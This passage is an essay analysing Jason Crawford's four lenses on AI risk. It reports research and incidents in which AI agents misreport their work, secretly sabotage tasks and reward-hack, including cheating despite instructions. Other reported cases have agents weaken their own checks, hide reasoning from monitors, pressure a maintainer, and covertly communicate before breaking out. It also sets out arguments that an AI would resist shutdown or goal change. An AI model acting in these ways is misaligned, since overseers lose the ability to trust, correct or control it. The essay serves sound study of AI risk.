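# Jason Crawford's four lenses on AI risks

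## The essay and the kind of sorting it offers

Jason Crawford's 800-word essay *Four lenses on AI risks* (2023) sorts fears about artificial intelligence by the comparison behind each one: AI as buggy software, a complex system, an agent with interests of its own, or a more advanced culture or species. Crawford calls each comparison a lens. He starts with what kind of thing AI is and leaves the reader to work out which fears follow, whereas most surveys of AI risk start with what might cause a disaster.

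Crawford came to the question from the technology business, not AI research. The Berkman Klein Center's short profile, *Jason Crawford*, says he spent 18 years as a software engineer, engineering manager and startup founder. According to Freethink's *Jason Crawford*, he began writing about progress in 2017. In August 2021 he launched a nonprofit, The Roots of Progress, to work out a philosophy of progress, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can a philosophy of progress make more possible?* (2021). He belongs to the progress studies movement, which studies how scientific, technological and economic progress happened and how to continue it. The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison named the movement in a 2019 article in *The Atlantic*. Crawford's *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, published by The Roots of Progress, holds that science, technology and industry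 are good because they promote human well-being, not in themselves. His essay's opening paragraph grants that AI will bring "extraordinary risks" along with its benefits, though a writer with his outlook has an obvious temptation to dismiss them.

Much of the worry about those risks came from a neighbouring movement, effective altruism. Its members try to work out, often by calculation, how to do the most good, and they fund much of the work on AI risk. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a published dialogue with Crawford, Clara Collier traces both movements to the same circle of Californian technologists and economists. They share a conviction that technology is the main force shaping human life.

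Crawford posted the essay on 28 March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum whose members had been arguing about AI risk for more than a decade. In a note at the top, he said that he had written it for a general audience, that regulars might find little new in it, and that he was posting it there first for comment. He then published it on his own blog and reprinted it in his newsletter. Also in March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel over the letter as a sign of an emerging identity-based conflict between people concerned with AI's present social effects and people concerned with the future dangers of powerful systems.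 Whether or not Crawford had the letter in mind, he presented several worries together when many readers felt pressed to pick one.

Under the first lens, AI is software and will have bugs, some of which will come to light only once people rely on it. Under the second, it is a complex system that may look stable and then fail quickly, as financial systems do. Under the third, it is an agent that may pursue aims other than those of the people it works for. Under the fourth, it is a separate, advanced culture or species that may do to humanity what expanding empires did to the societies they met, or what humans did to other animals.

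### Reference classes and cruxes

Crawford says that each lens puts AI in a different reference class, and he hopes that the lenses will help people find cruxes. Both terms are common on LessWrong but less so elsewhere, so they are explained here with a single example set in a kitchen.

A couple want to replace their kitchen. She looks at the renovations on their street, most of which ran months late, and wants to cancel the party they had planned for June. He sees the job as furniture assembly, because the new cupboards are the same size as the old ones, and expects to finish in a weekend, as other people have. Each of them has chosen a reference class, a group of familiar things whose record is used to predict how a new thing will turn out. Both may have their figures right, but they disagree about which class the job belongs to, and more figures about either class won't settle that. Finding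 out whether the pipes have to move might. If she would stop worrying on learning that the pipes can stay, then whether they have to move is her crux, the point in a disagreement that would change her conclusion if she changed her mind about it.

Anything belongs to many classes with different track records, and those records don't determine which class to use. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. AI is an awkward case because it is clearly software, fairly clearly a complex system, and comparable, more contestably, to a rival species. In the essay, Crawford considers the four classes in turn, along with the worries each one raises, instead of choosing among them.

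He gives two reasons for doing so, besides the general one of taking the problem seriously. One is that a reference class comes with a history, so a lens can help people "to start learning from the past". If AI resembles software, people can draw on decades of engineering practice; if it resembles an agent, they can draw on what societies have learned about keeping employees and politicians honest. This seems right to the extent that each resemblance holds. But Crawford offers no way to test that extent, and a precedent drawn from a resemblance that fails where it matters most could be worse than no precedent.

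His other, more tentative reason is that the lenses "could also be useful" for finding cruxes, since people who disagree about AI risk might disagree about which lenses are plausible. He adds that a person's worry about existential risk (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) probably depends on whether that person thinks the culture-or-species scenarios are "far-fetched" or will obviously happen.

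The kitchen example gives a reason to doubt this. The couple disagreed over which heading to choose, but the crux was the plumbing. Someone who finds the species comparison far-fetched presumably has a reason too. They may think that AI will never get so far ahead of people, that it will have no aims of its own, or that someone will always be able to switch it off. Any of these could be the crux, so the lens is only a place to start asking.

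*Why They Disagree* (2025), a later attempt to map such disagreements, gives the doubt some support. It breaks public arguments about AI risk into numbered premises, lists where two speakers diverge, and separates the root divergences from those that follow from them. One comparison, between Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who dismisses the danger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, finds four divergences, two of them roots. The first root is that Andreessen holds that the arguments for existential risk have no testable content, while Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario that one could test. The second is that Andreessen holds that the arguments contradict themselves, while Yudkowsky sets out what he takes to be a coherent path by which an AI could escape human control. Andreessen also finds the destruction of humanity wildly improbable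 and Yudkowsky finds it plausible, but the paper treats this difference as a consequence of their disagreement over coherence.

Andreessen and Yudkowsky do differ in the way Crawford describes, with one finding AI risk far-fetched and the other finding it obvious, but this difference stems from a dispute about what counts as a good argument. One pair of speakers proves little, and these two have views that are unusually far apart. For two people with more moderate views, a difference over lenses may well be closer to the root of their disagreement.

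Crawford does not rank the lenses or attach a probability to any scenario. He says that worry about extinction probably depends on one's view of the culture-or-species lens, but he does not give his own view. He also says he has no solutions yet. The closest he comes to advice is a minimum standard under the agent lens, that people should not give AI more power than they would give a human, or watch it less closely.

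### Reception

The essay drew little direct response. It received five comments on LessWrong, most of them friendly. One reader praised trying several lenses before settling on a position. Another, a researcher tired of what he called "ill-informed drive-by takes", said he would send the post to family members who asked about the subject. A third suggested a sharper image for the culture-or-species lens, borrowed from Yudkowsky, of an alien civilisation that is stuck inside a computer and wants independence. Another admirer, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to the newsletter reprint, which ran beneath *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?*, and planned to use the lenses in his own thinking.

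Only two comments challenged the argument. One asked how Crawford's minimum standard followed from the mere existence of laws, reputations and other checks on human behaviour. The other asked for an addition to the list.

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, had Crawford on its podcast that July. The episode, *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI* (2023), runs for an hour and 26 minutes, of which about six minutes cover the four lenses and another two cover how analogies cause disagreement. The essay has otherwise had little influence. Academic writers on AI risk appear not to cite it, and its vocabulary of lenses has not caught on.

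Crawford kept working on the problem of people talking past one another. In June 2023 he proposed a four-level scale of technological safety to address it. In November 2025 he spoke with Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund at *AI Triad*, a Berkman Klein Center event at Harvard. The discussion was meant to identify where accelerationists, people who fear existential risk, and sceptics of both disagree.

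### Sorting by cause, and the absence of misuse

A LessWrong user called Throwaway2367 suggested adding AI "as a tool", which, like any tool, can serve a malicious user at other people's expense. This one-sentence comment is the best objection the essay received. Comparing Crawford's lenses with the more usual way of sorting AI risks shows why.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) appeared less than three months after Crawford's essay. It also addresses a wide audience and has four headings, but sorts the risks by cause. In malicious use, someone sets out to do harm with AI. In the AI race, competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or to hand decisions over to them. Organisational risks are accidents, which arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the institutions that build them. Rogue AIs are systems that people fail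 to control. The paper labels these causes intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal.

Sorting by cause is useful in practice because each heading comes with a set of remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest countering malicious use with better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers; the race with regulation and international coordination; accidents with audits and layered defences; and rogue AIs with research into control. Their method is still the standard one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, divides its subject into misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues the wrong goals) and systemic risks such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

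Such a list explains less well why a reasonable person might reject a whole category of risk. A reader who thinks rogue AI is science fiction will learn from Hendrycks and colleagues what it would involve, but will not easily see which assumption separates the two sides. Crawford's question about what AI resembles is more helpful for identifying that assumption, though it does not always succeed, as the kitchen example shows.

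The two lists only partly match. Rogue AIs fall under Crawford's agent lens and his culture-or-species lens. Organisational risks overlap with the complex-system lens, and here Hendrycks and colleagues argue from precedent, much as Crawford does. They cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the *Challenger* space shuttle. The AI race and malicious use are dangers that begin with people, and they have no counterpart among Crawford's lenses, which all place the danger in the AI itself: in its bugs, its dynamics, its aims or its superiority. Crawford does mention "ruinous competition", but as something that rules must prevent among independent agents, and he doesn't discuss laboratories or governments racing to build AI.

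Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case that illustrates the gap. In 2022, researchers took an AI system that designed new medicines by proposing non-toxic molecules, and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that might be deadlier. None of the four lenses fits this case. The software had no bug, no complex system collapsed without warning, and the AI was nothing like a superior civilisation. Nor was there a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your goals and not their own. The case is alarming because the system did exactly what its users asked.

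"Tool", like "software" and "agent", describes what AI is like, while "misuse" describes what somebody intended, so misuse is not quite a missing lens. "Tool" also names a reference class with a long record, which includes explosives, firearms, pharmaceuticals and laboratory equipment. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the harms AI could do to whole societies, likewise treats intention separately. It first sets aside harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible, then sorts the rest by what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions.

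The two categories also don't always coincide in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues count deliberately releasing an uncontrolled AI agent as malicious use, even though such an agent is dangerous because it doesn't behave like a tool. And tools can hurt people without anyone misusing them.

Throwaway2367 was therefore right to ask for a tool lens. Adding one is consistent with Crawford's scheme, since he offered "several lenses" and never called them a complete set. It is still odd that he didn't use the reference class of powerful technologies as a lens, because his opening sentence compares AI with cars, planes, drugs and radiation, all of which people use, well or badly.

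This matters for the first of his two purposes. Societies have mostly managed dangerous tools by controlling who may have them, through licences, prescriptions, export rules and liability. None of the four lenses leads directly to this kind of control. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they say AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. They treat the risk of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number. That is probably too simple, since most people who gain the skill won't want to use it that way, but their argument requires only a few who do.

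If someone took Crawford's list as complete, it would also suggest that an AI is safe if it is free of bugs, predictable and loyal to its owner. Hendrycks and colleagues open their discussion of malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the religious cult whose chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. A loyal and reliable AI would be the most useful kind for a cult like that.

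## AI as software, as a complex system and as an agent

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer hands its purchasing to an AI. The system reads quotations, chooses suppliers, negotiates prices and orders the tyres, chains and steel tubing, and the directors judge it by how much money it saves. Although nobody involved means any harm, the arrangement can go wrong in a different way under each of Crawford's first three lenses, and a precaution against one kind of failure may do nothing to prevent the others.

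### Software

Crawford argues that AI will have bugs because all software does. Software has more bugs the more complex it is and the less people understand it, and AI is so complex that people can only train it, not design it, so he considers bugs certain. Testing catches some bugs, but others appear only in real use, so he expects some of AI's bugs to be found only then.

The argument depends mostly on the middle step, which treats AI as a complex system. To train a model, developers adjust a vast number of numerical settings until its outputs score well, instead of writing out rules for it to follow. Crawford overstates the contrast a little, since people still design the network's structure, pick its training data and decide what counts as a good score. But nobody writes the rule that makes the purchasing AI prefer one chain supplier to another. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional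 describes neural networks as "not so much designed as they are grown" and predicts limits to how far anyone will be able to explain them.

Crawford says that how bad the bugs will be depends on what the software controls, and he mentions vehicles, factories and power plants. A bug in a purchasing system mostly wastes money. The three steps of the argument don't cover severity. They are a good reason to be careful about where people install AI, but they give no reason to fear extinction, and Crawford doesn't use them for that.

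The comparison with ordinary software is weakest for fixing mistakes. If an ordinary purchasing program confuses boxes with single pieces and orders 50 times too many chains, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. But if a trained AI has come to favour suppliers who write long, courteous quotations, because such quotations happened to go with good prices in its training, there is no faulty line of code to correct.

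OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of this kind. OpenAI's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later noticed that a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward that, in 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, scored answers with a goblin or gremlin higher than answers to the same problem without one. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training material.

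Users and staff came across the goblins in production, as one would expect from Crawford's third step. OpenAI did find the cause and remove the reward, which is a reason not to despair about debugging. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblins. The bicycle maker could likewise instruct its AI to ignore good manners in a quotation, but the AI would still have the underlying preference.

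In a July essay on whether AI would seek power, Crawford (2023) listed several reassuring arguments that he considered too weak, including the argument that AI's problems are normal software bugs and need only normal software testing. Against it he quoted the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who holds that neural networks raise control problems that standard engineering ideas don't address. This is consistent with the March essay, which never called ordinary testing sufficient. But it makes the software lens less useful, because much of what programmers have learned is how to find and change a faulty line of code.

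### A complex system

Steinhardt's reason for doubting ordinary engineering is, in effect, Crawford's second lens, AI as a complex system. Crawford calls complex systems highly non-linear, meaning that effects are not proportional to their causes. One small change may have no visible effect, and another may bring down the whole system. He adds that nobody can, in practice, fully understand such a system, least of all the ways it can fail.

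Steinhardt's *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023) explains the mechanism in more detail. The parts of a complex adaptive system keep responding to one another, so effects become causes in turn, and the system behaves in ways that nobody can trace to a single part. For example, a city builds a highway to relieve congestion, but the new road attracts new drivers and congestion gets worse.

Crawford's example is the financial system. He doesn't describe a specific episode, but the US market crash of 6 May 2010 fits. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, as reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* is the official account. It is a set of documents by staff of the two US market regulators, who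 released their main findings that September.

According to those findings, as summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader had an algorithm sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) to protect an existing holding of shares. Every minute, the algorithm offered contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it completed the order within 20 minutes.

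The sale began at 2:32pm, when worried investors were already holding back, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Those sales pushed prices down and added to trading volume. Because the algorithm set its pace by volume, a burst of selling by others made it sell faster.

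The algorithm followed its instructions, and the fast traders were cutting their risk, as such firms do. One could call the lack of a price limit a fault, and a careful reviewer might have asked for a limit, but in a calm market the same instructions might have done little harm. The complex-system lens therefore covers failures that the software lens leaves out, those in which no part is broken.

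The bicycle maker could face the same problem. Suppose its competitors also use purchasing AIs, and a fire closes a factory that makes bicycle chains. Each system sensibly orders a few months early. The early orders empty the warehouses, which looks like a worse shortage, so each system orders more. Each would pass a test on its own, because the problem appears only when they all buy at once. Crawford seems to have been thinking of something like this in July, when he asked what would happen once systems that exploit loopholes were running supply chains and financial markets.

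Steinhardt's proposed remedies therefore resemble financial regulation more than debugging. He suggests avoiding self-reinforcing feedback loops and training models to have limited aims, much as regulators make banks limit their exposure to certain risks. He also recommends using a variety of models instead of many copies of one, though he concedes that a group of systems with different goals might behave worse as a whole.

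It is less clear that a single neural network belongs in this class. Steinhardt admits that artificial neurons, unlike drivers or firms, don't adapt as agents, and that neural networks did not yet commonly resist change or have goals of their own when he wrote. One reader objected that his thesis is nearly circular if "complex" just means hard to understand. The same reader pointed out that GPT-4 had written some of the post, which suggested that such systems are fairly easy to control. The argument is stronger when the complex system is a market full of AIs, because markets provide real precedents. However, the 2010 crash reversed itself, so it is evidence of sudden failure but not of lasting ruin.

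### An agent

A market can crash without anyone wanting something the others would object to. Crawford's third lens, AI as an agent, covers conflicts of aim. Principal–agent problems are hard to solve because the agent usually knows more about what it has done than the principal, the party it acts for. In a classic example from company purchasing, a human buyer can steer orders to a supplier who pays a kickback, while the directors see only an invoice.

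In the July essay, Crawford counts a system as goal-seeking if it can act to bring about a target state of the world, as a thermostat does with temperature. An AI can meet this definition without being greedy. In March 2023 he had written that chatbots and image generators were not autonomous agents, but that people would "inevitably" create and deploy such agents. In July he explained that they would be too valuable not to build.

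Many such agents now exist. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that developers are giving agents more tools and more permission to act without human input. One of their examples, an AI running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, resembles the bicycle maker's arrangement. Anthropic revealed the shop in June 2025. According to its *Project Vend* (2025), the AI was good at finding suppliers in the first phase but made too many mistakes to be worth hiring. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. By summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues described the shop as profitable. "Inevitably" is a strong word for something that companies chose to do, but Crawford's forecast came true in about three years.

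Crawford distinguishes three ways an agent can fail its principal. One is to misreport its aims, like a demagogue who claims to represent the people while seeking power and riches. The purchasing AI would do this if it told the directors it had taken the best offer when it had picked the supplier for some other reason.

False reports of success are the easiest part of this to measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research group Transluce in August 2026, covers 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software for people. One language model judged each session against a written standard, and another challenged every severe verdict. Agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own, where "severely" means that the false claim was blatant or had serious consequences. One agent asked its user sixteen questions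 through a broken tool, got sixteen blank replies, and wrote up a list of decisions that the user had never made.

That is bad reporting but not quite demagoguery, because Transluce counted misleading claims whether or not the agent had anything to hide. Lynch and colleagues looked for hidden aims directly. They put twelve models in a simulated workplace and gave each a task that, in the script, it had already objected to. One model secretly undermined the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten never did. The researchers had tuned the scenario to find failures, so the result shows that current models can behave this way but is little evidence of how often they would.

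The second failure is to meet the literal terms of a goal while defeating its purpose. Crawford's example is an employee who chases a bonus at the company's expense. AI researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had collected around 60 examples by 2020 (*Specification gaming*). In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, an agent trained on human ratings to grasp an object learned to fool the rater by hovering between the object and the camera. The bicycle maker would have this problem if it rewarded its AI for discounts off the list price, because the AI might then seek out suppliers who inflate their list prices.

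In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested recent models in eight settings. In one, a model is short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter, and its emails give it chances to log sales that don't count, such as a colleague's. Every leading model they tested gamed the measure at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used to improve reasoning. In each pair, the model with this training gamed its task more often, with increases ranging from 32% to 170%. Telling models not to use the particular trick brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but helped much less in the coding ones. This remedy also requires knowing the trick in advance, and few employers could list every one.

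Those results complicate the remark Crawford uses to link this lens to the first, that computers do exactly what you tell them, though not always what you want. The remark fits the Lego arm well, and Krakovna and colleagues likewise blame the way people specify tasks, not a flaw in the learning algorithm, but it fits newer models less well. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models cheated on its tasks while showing that they knew users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the cheating rates that METR measured under different instructions. The rate was 80% with the original wording, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. It was at least 70% with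 every wording.

Gaming also makes it hard to know how capable an agent is. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by adding code to its submissions to expose hidden tests. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 if it counts as success, and METR trusts neither figure. Directors who judge a purchasing AI by its reported savings could be just as unable to tell how well it performs.

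In Crawford's third failure, some agents learn to follow the rules and others learn "don't get caught", however much training the group gets. This happens because training rewards what the evaluator can see, so an agent that breaks a rule unnoticed scores as well as one that keeps it, or better. Steinhardt warned against starting a model with error-prone overseers and improving them gradually, because the model could get better at deceiving them at the same pace. Rogero describes a related effect in the many models that write out their reasoning. Monitors can often spot cheating there, but if developers penalise a model for what the monitors find, it may learn to hide the reasoning and go on cheating.

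There is some evidence of this outside training. Agents seriously weakened the checks on their own work without permission in 1.9% of the public sessions that Transluce studied. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included a model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI was able to notice. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have become better at hiding it. That worry is sensible but awkward, because a clean record would then be weak evidence of good behaviour.

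### The rule on power and scrutiny

Crawford lists the checks that societies use on people, such as laws and reputation, and then sets a minimum standard that nobody should give AI "any more power or freedom, with any less scrutiny" than a human. M. Y. Zuo asked in a comment on Crawford's LessWrong post how the standard follows from the list, but got no answer.

Zuo had a point, because people's need for supervision implies nothing about AI without two further premises: that AI agents will misbehave in similar ways, and that nobody yet has good grounds to trust them more than people. Findings like Transluce's and METR's now support the first premise. The second isn't true of everything called AI, let alone all software. Companies let ordinary programs pay thousands of invoices overnight because the task is narrow and the programs have a long record, though they would never let one clerk do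 this unsupervised. A purchasing AI might one day earn similar trust. Crawford's rule makes sense as a starting point, but less so as a permanent limit that evidence can't change.

It may also be too lenient, because the checks on people rely on human circumstances and limits. A crooked buyer has a career to lose and may go to prison. A $5,000 cap on each order restrains someone who places ten orders a day far more than a system that places ten a minute. If a thousand firms use the same model, any bad habit it has affects all of them. An agent can even use a person's reputation to put pressure on them. Lynch and colleagues mention a real incident in which the maintainer of a software library turned down an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack to make him change his mind.

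Employers can, however, watch an AI far more closely than they could decently watch a person. They can log every message, read its working notes and run the same negotiation twenty times to see what it does. But they may not do so. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months in 2026 exploiting one of the company's internal systems, first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator control, and OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the access, patched the flaws and continued the training. Days later the models found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. A firm would be unlikely to let a human buyer return to work within a week of being caught with stolen keys to the accounts department.

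At least one leading developer has therefore fallen short of the standard that Crawford called a minimum. Outside scrutiny is also limited. METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about Sol that rested on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A developer could correct these failures to apply the rule. But the rule itself depends on a principal strong enough to take power back, and the principal would no longer be strong enough in the extreme version of the problem that Crawford describes under his fourth lens.

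## AI as a more advanced culture or species

Crawford's fourth lens concerns an agent too powerful for anyone to remove. Crawford compares AI to the expanding Western empires, which quickly dominated every other culture, even relatively advanced China, and to early humans, who appeared among the other animals and soon dominated the Earth.

Crawford gives a best and a worst outcome for each comparison. People facing a more advanced culture might assimilate and gain its benefits, or the newcomers might enslave them or wipe them out. People facing a more intelligent species might live as its pets, better off than they could have made themselves but no longer in control. Or the species might exploit them like livestock, exterminate them like pests, or drive them extinct through neglect. Neglect deserves the most attention because it requires no hostility, and humans have wiped out many species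 they had nothing against. Japan achieved a better outcome than any on Crawford's list when it adopted Western industry in the nineteenth century and kept its independence.

Crawford calls both comparisons an extreme version of the principal–agent problem, with an agent far more powerful than its principal. Neither fits that description very well, because Cortés was not an agent of the Aztecs, nor were humans agents of the mammoths. The East India Company is a closer match. In 1765 the Mughal emperor appointed it to collect his taxes in Bengal, which formally made it his agent, although its army had defeated his the year before. The difference matters because people who train and employ an agent that might later rule them can test it, limit it or refuse it, a chance that an invaded people never gets.

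Within days of the essay, Crawford posted a draft on the Progress Forum, a discussion site for progress studies, but then decided not to publish it as it stood. The draft reduced the case for doom to three claims. The first is that AI will become a goal-seeking agent far smarter than any person. It need not have a new kind of mind. It might be enough to match a brilliant human who had read everything, thought a thousand times faster and could split into teams. The second claim is that its goals will differ from ours. The third is that every precaution will fail, including tests, off switches and other AIs acting as police, perhaps so suddenly that nobody gets to learn from a smaller disaster.

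A purchasing AI that favors courteous suppliers already has goals that differ from its employer's, but it threatens nobody's survival because the directors can switch it off. The case for existential risk therefore depends mostly on the claims about superior ability and failed precautions. The examples of empires and early humans illustrate what can happen when one group is far more powerful than another, but they don't establish whether AI will become that much more powerful than humans.

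### Crawford's doubts

In the draft, Crawford doubted that intelligence alone could open such a gap. Empires won through the science, technology, infrastructure and wealth that their intelligence had produced over time, and a human without such aids is no match for most animals. Even a very clever AI would start without that compounding advantage. He also doubted that a scheming AI would succeed on its first attempt, since even geniuses usually don't.

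Crawford's account of the empires is convincing, but it is less reassuring about AI than it would be about an invader, because an AI could use humanity's accumulated advantage without building its own. Cortés had to bring his guns across an ocean. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of our published science, and companies connect it to their accounts and factories because it is useful there.

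Events have so far supported Crawford's view of first attempts, since a crash revealed that OpenAI models had been exploiting an internal system. But a failed attempt is a useful warning only if people act differently because of it, and OpenAI kept training the models, which soon broke out by another route.

One commenter on the draft, who put the chance of doom at about 65%, replied that AI need not be all-powerful, only more advanced than anything humanity can muster against it. The commenter argued that the present-day United States would always win a war against the whole world of the year 1200, which had roughly the same population. The United States would indeed win, but because of technology such as aircraft and antibiotics, not cleverer citizens, so the example supports Crawford's view of why empires win.

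The same commenter had a better reply: people might gradually lose control of the economy by building AI into it. The AI wouldn't have to plot a takeover or succeed on its first attempt. It would become stronger than its principal mostly because the principal had become weaker. For example, the bicycle manufacturer might dismiss its human buyers, and then the last manager who understood the contracts. A few years later, the directors could still switch the system off, but the company would run out of tyres within days.

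### How much anyone can predict

Crawford was struck by how widely intelligent people disagreed about the risk. Yudkowsky was certain of doom, the blogger Scott Alexander put the probability at 33%, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson implied a figure below 2%, and Tyler Cowen thought nobody could know. Borrowing terms from the writer Charles Mann, Crawford called those who wanted to slow or stop AI "prophets" and their opponents "wizards". He concluded that their deepest disagreement was over how much anyone can predict about AI.

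The prophets, as Crawford describes them, reason that the superior intelligence is always in control, so people will lose control once AI is more intelligent than they are. They see this much as an astronomer sees an asteroid on course to hit Earth. The wizards see Knightian uncertainty, which is too deep for anyone to give a meaningful probability. Underlying this disagreement is a dispute between Bayesians, who will put a probability on anything, however little evidence they have, and followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, such as the physicist David Deutsch, who think it irrational to do so for questions that good explanations don't cover. Crawford leaned towards the wizards because AI, unlike orbital mechanics, is neither simple nor well understood.

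This undercuts the hope he expressed days earlier that asking people which lens they find plausible would help locate their crux. A follower of Popper can agree that AI might turn out like a conquering empire and still refuse to forecast that it will. Two people can both find the species comparison apt, yet one may put the odds of extinction at 2% and the other at 99%. They disagree about how much a comparison can support, and asking them to pick a lens won't reveal that. *Why They Disagree* supports this, since one of the two root disagreements it found between Andreessen and Yudkowsky was whether the arguments for existential risk have any testable content.

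If nobody can estimate the risk, however, nobody can call it small. Crawford accepted that people have to act anyway, and he advised proceeding with caution. He admitted that the gamble appealed to him, saying that if an alien fleet were about to pass Earth by, he would want to call out to it. He also sympathised with Aaronson, who might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Such a limit is hard to reconcile with Knightian uncertainty, because keeping a risk below 2% requires estimating it.

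### Power as a means to other goals

Conquerors wanted land and gold, but it isn't obvious why an AI whose goal is to buy cheap bicycle chains would try to rule anyone. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek survival, resources and power as means to those goals. Steve Omohundro proposed the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that the classical arguments about AI risk date from a time when the most advanced machine learning did things like rank search results.

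In his July 2023 essay, Crawford sets out the reasoning for an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of π:

- Better hardware and software would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to improve itself.
- It will calculate none if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.
- It will also fail if somebody gives it a different goal, such as calculating *e*. Judged by its present goal, that would be a disaster, so it has a reason to resist.
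- Money, influence and computing power would help with all of this, so it has a reason to acquire them.

The argument does not depend on the π example. If it is sound, it refutes two common reassurances: that AI will pursue only the goals people give it, and that people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

Crawford observed that principal–agent problems are everywhere, but that they usually involve politicians taking bribes or lawyers overbilling rather than attempts to take over the world. He looked for evidence that AI would be different by going through everything on the subject cited in two general accounts of AI risk. One was Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in which Carlsmith argues in six steps that building highly capable agents could lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Crawford concluded that power-seeking had neither a strong theoretical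 nor a strong empirical basis.

The main theoretical work was *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a position, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged across the goals it might have. In a much simplified example, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in one of two places. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three end states in six different orders. The agent does best by switching itself off in two of them and by entering the room in the other four, so staying on is better for most goals drawn up in this way. Crawford objected that the result shows only that a larger set of end states is more likely to contain the best one for a goal picked at random. He thought this added little to the common-sense point that it is good to have options.

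OpenAI researchers had two pairs of AI agents play tens of millions of games of hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or seeking well. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in a room with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away. Eventually the hiders learned to lock up everything movable at the start of each game. Carlsmith took this as a sign that AI can discover the value of acquiring resources. Crawford replied that the agents had opponents and useful tools, and that the hiders ignored the ramps until the seekers began using them. He considered this a long way from an AI that seizes the world's resources to play better chess, but conceded that a more intelligent agent might have thought further ahead.

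### Who wants an extreme optimiser?

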